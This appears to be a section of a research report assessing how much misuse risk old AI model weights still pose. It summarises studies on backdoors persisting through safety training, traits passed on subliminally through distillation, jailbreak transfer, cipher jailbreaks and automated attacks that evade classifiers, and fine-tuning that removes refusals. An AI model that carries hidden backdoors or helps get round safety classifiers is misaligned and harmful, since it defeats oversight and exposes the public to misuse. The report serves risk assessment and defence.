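Even a low transfer rate can be useful to an attacker who develops prompts offline on an old model. If each of ten prompts had an independent 20% chance of working on a hosted model, at least one would work 89% of the time. The provider would see at most ten attempts, whereas developing an attack directly on its service might take hundreds. The actual chance that at least one works is probably lower than 89%, because prompts developed on the same old model tend to fail together.

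### Backdoors that survive further training

Fine-tuning can also leave a planted backdoor in place. If the trigger never appears in the new training data, the unwanted behaviour never occurs during training, so nothing corrects it. A company could therefore fine-tune a downloaded model, test it thoroughly and still sell a product that contains the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes backdoors from models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave a later one. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to respond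 more precisely to its real trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Later tests had mixed results. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by news from after the model's training. Safety fine-tuning removed these more effectively than it removed simpler backdoors, though the difference was smaller in a larger model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted four kinds of attack by altering 0.1% of the pre-training data. Three measurably persisted through later instruction and safety training, but the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not.

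Attacks might also spread through model merging. Zhe and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 and 2025 in which backdoors passed from one model into a merged one.

The researchers planted all these backdoors themselves, so the results don't show how common backdoors are in the models people download. A backdoor is harder for strangers to exploit than a public jailbreak, because they need to know the trigger. Training a new model from scratch on clean data would avoid the problem, but fine-tuning the old weights again might not.

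### Traits passed on through training data

A model can also influence a successor through distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can pick up traits not visible in the text its teacher generates.

In one experiment, the researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the required format and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, but the student still gave harmful or otherwise troubling answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions.

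The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same starting model. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let the student have the starting weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. If J describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

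ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ. The result is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever text the developer uses for training. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee no longer holds.

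Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Their proof covers a single small training step, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer over a full training run.

One exception to the pattern was that GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other. The researchers report that the two models had the same starting weights. A new version can therefore be close enough to an old one for this route to work, even though customers see only two different names.

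The condition that teacher and student share starting weights also helps explain why Lee, Foote and colleagues could make unlearning last by distilling into a student with random starting weights. A developer who wants to reuse an old model's output can likewise reduce the risk by training a student with different starting weights. The developer still has to filter the output for visible bad behaviour, because a student can learn that from the text whatever its starting weights.

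## How much harm can an old model still do?

An old model's weights stay the same while better models keep becoming free to download. Attackers who have a choice will usually use a better model, so the harm that depends on any particular old model should shrink with time. This is true for many kinds of misuse, but not where newer models lack something the old one has, or where the old model was already good enough for the crime.

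### Comparing an old model with the alternatives

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how much of that harm happens without open models and how society already defends against it. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Only one of seven earlier studies of misuse had covered every step.

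They applied the steps to two threats. They rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that any had used open models this way. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop and easily get around any safeguards.

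An old model's answers need to be compared with those of the alternatives again as the alternatives improve. By 2026, a dozen free models may give an answer that only one model could give in 2024. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it found that weaker models could match the exploit demonstration from Fable 5.

### How quickly free models catch up

Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, whose weights are private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates the gap in cyber abilities only. The table also includes two estimates listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

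| Estimate | What it covers | How far behind open models are |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

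In its 2025 tests, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again since July.

These estimates suggest how long a jailbreak of a hosted model stays useful. Someone who jailbroke Opus 4.5 in November 2025 could probably get better help with cyberattacks than any open model offered. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 offered similar help at about half the price. When AISI tested recent open models, safeguards hardly hindered it, so attackers no longer needed Opus 4.5 for that level of help.

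Old open models lose their advantage in the same way. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download by April 2026, scores 151.6. That difference is larger than the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but its exact size is doubtful because the uncertainty ranges of the two open models' scores almost touch.

The lag could also grow. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the most recent leading models. Until open models catch up, a jailbreak of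 Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would remain valuable, even after the model's developer releases a successor.

### When a newer model is no substitute

An old model can be worse than a newer one on average and still be better at the one ability an attacker wants. Suppose an old open model learned a hazardous subject during training. Its successor is better at nearly everything else, but its developers filtered that subject out of its training data. The scores below are invented.

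| Tool | General ability | Hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, unfiltered | 60 | 50 |
| New model, filtered | 80 | 20 |
| Web search alone | – | 15 |

The old model's marginal value to an attacker is its score on the hazardous subject minus the best alternative's score. Before the new model came out, that was 50 − 15 = 35. Afterwards it is 50 − 20 = 30, so the old model keeps most of its value even though it is worse in general. If another company then releases an unfiltered model that scores 55, the old model's marginal value falls to zero, but the danger does not decrease.

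Subtracting scores is a simplification because an attacker could use both models, taking facts from the old one and asking the new one to reason about them. Filtering the new model therefore protects the public less if a capable unfiltered model is already available.

Light filtering may not create this situation. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model scored about as well on biology as a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

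### What better tools add to fixed weights

People can make an old model more capable by improving the software around it or training it further. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early general statement of this. It reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and generating many solutions and choosing the best.

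To compare the techniques, they asked how much extra computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If C is the computing power that trained the original model, and C′ is what it would take to train a model that does as well without the technique, the gain is

C′/C

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so on these tests the fine-tuning improved the small model as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computing power as the small model's original training.

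Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues based their figures on other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one. Most gains applied only to particular kinds of task, so a gain of 20 doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the computing power.

A newer measurement concerns hacking. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tried to improve a 2024 open-weight coding model without outside help or a stronger model. They tried five methods:

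- giving the model more attempts at each task;
- allowing it more steps per attempt;
- having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
- having it redesign the workflow it follows;
- fine-tuning it on its own successful solutions.

Only the last of these changes the weights. Using one high-end graphics processor for eight hours, the researchers raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting rate (a rise from 50% to 70%, for example, would be 40%). The 36 test puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended system.

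Hacking suits this kind of improvement because a program can usually check at once whether an attempt worked. An attacker can also retry as often as necessary against some targets, such as a copy of a program on their own computer, but not against others, such as a login page that locks the account. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so similar gains would be much harder to get.

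Better tools make an old model more dangerous than it was at release, but they don't necessarily restore its marginal value, because an attacker can usually give the same tools to a newer open model. Davidson and colleagues also note that many of these techniques work only once a model is large enough. The tools matter most where no newer model is a good substitute, or where the old model was almost capable enough to be useful for some crime.

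### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can try to estimate the effect of later improvements before releasing a model's weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

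They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing general ability. They then trained the model further on biology, giving it a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles. They compared the results with those of three other open models and OpenAI's own o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

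Further training improved the biology results considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

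The hacking results barely improved. The original model had never refused those tasks, browsing rarely helped, and most failures came from general problems such as poor time management. On the simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either area. OpenAI then released the weights. The company was judging its own product, but it had tested what a determined attacker might do by retraining the model, which many developers had not done.

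The comparison with other open models is less certain. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were small and their tools were simple.

The test also reflects the tools available in August 2025. Tools have improved since then, so someone today may be able to get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Even so, the model's marginal risk has probably fallen, because much stronger open models are now available. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that you can't tell from a comparison at release how much harm a model will do later.

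Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks acceptable, but the risk could still build up to a dangerous level. Developers therefore need a limit on absolute risk as well.

### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make the answer less accurate, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%, because it has lost 20 of its 80 points. Nikolić and colleagues measured the tax in 2025 on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It ranged from almost nothing for some methods, including fine-tuning, to over 90% for methods that have another model reword the request, such as PAIR and TAP.

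*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of stronger models much less. The researchers tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a code or cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as an attacker might.

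When jailbroken, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Even then, Opus at that setting beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. A major reason was that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not. Opus lost only 2% of its accuracy under one automated attack, which searches for text that gets a request past the classifier. That attack evaded Anthropic's classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model.

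The study measured accuracy on harmless questions and assumes the results carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to do on its own, some jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, so the loss may still matter for complicated projects.

A weaker model loses more accuracy when an attacker has to use a complicated jailbreak, which is mildly reassuring for old hosted versions. But a simple jailbreak may work on an old version with poor safeguards, and it usually reduces accuracy less. People with downloaded weights can avoid most of this loss by removing refusals from the model, as the makers of thousands of altered copies have done.

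### Whether defences keep up

An old model becomes less useful to attackers if its targets improve. Defenders can run the same model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds. Once everyone has installed the fixes, attackers need new flaws, which the model may not be able to find because its abilities don't improve.

But installing fixes takes time, and publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated searches for flaws as low, but they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, so their rating now needs fresh evidence.

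The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a dispute over whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because an old model that is useless against a large technology company may still work against an organisation that hasn't updated its computers for years.

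### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from already-released weights comes from image models. Kapoor and colleagues cite several cases of people using open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. They conclude that even if future models have robust safeguards, people will continue to misuse the ones already released. Older models' pictures are realistic enough to humiliate or blackmail someone, even if newer models may produce better ones.

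Measuring marginal risk one model at a time can also understate the harm. If ten old models can all make such pictures, removing any one of them would prevent almost no harm, so each has a marginal risk near zero, even though together they cause a great deal of harm. For this kind of abuse, it makes more sense to assess all the available models as a group.

Evidence of harm from older language models is more limited. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that it linked to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The malware prompted an open-weight Qwen2.5 coding model to generate commands for collecting information and copying documents from infected computers. This documents the use of a 2024 model in a real attack, but a programmer could have written those commands into the malware beforehand. The malware also accessed the model through Hugging Face's servers,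 so the company could cut off access.

A month later, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The prototype showed that someone could build such a program around a small open model, but not that criminals had done so.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests of written answers can't show whether a model helps somebody do dangerous work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues addressed this in a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone, then had them attempt tasks that represented steps in virus research.

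The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, completing the core series of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so with language models and about five (6.6%) without them. The group with language models did better on most individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

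The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Even if the models had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

Open models from the same period were generally weaker than the best hosted ones, so the result is some evidence that those old weights, with the tools of the time, would also have helped novices little. It doesn't directly apply to trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. It also can't show what the same weights could do with better tools, or what the stronger open models of 2026 could do for a novice. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of those newer models.
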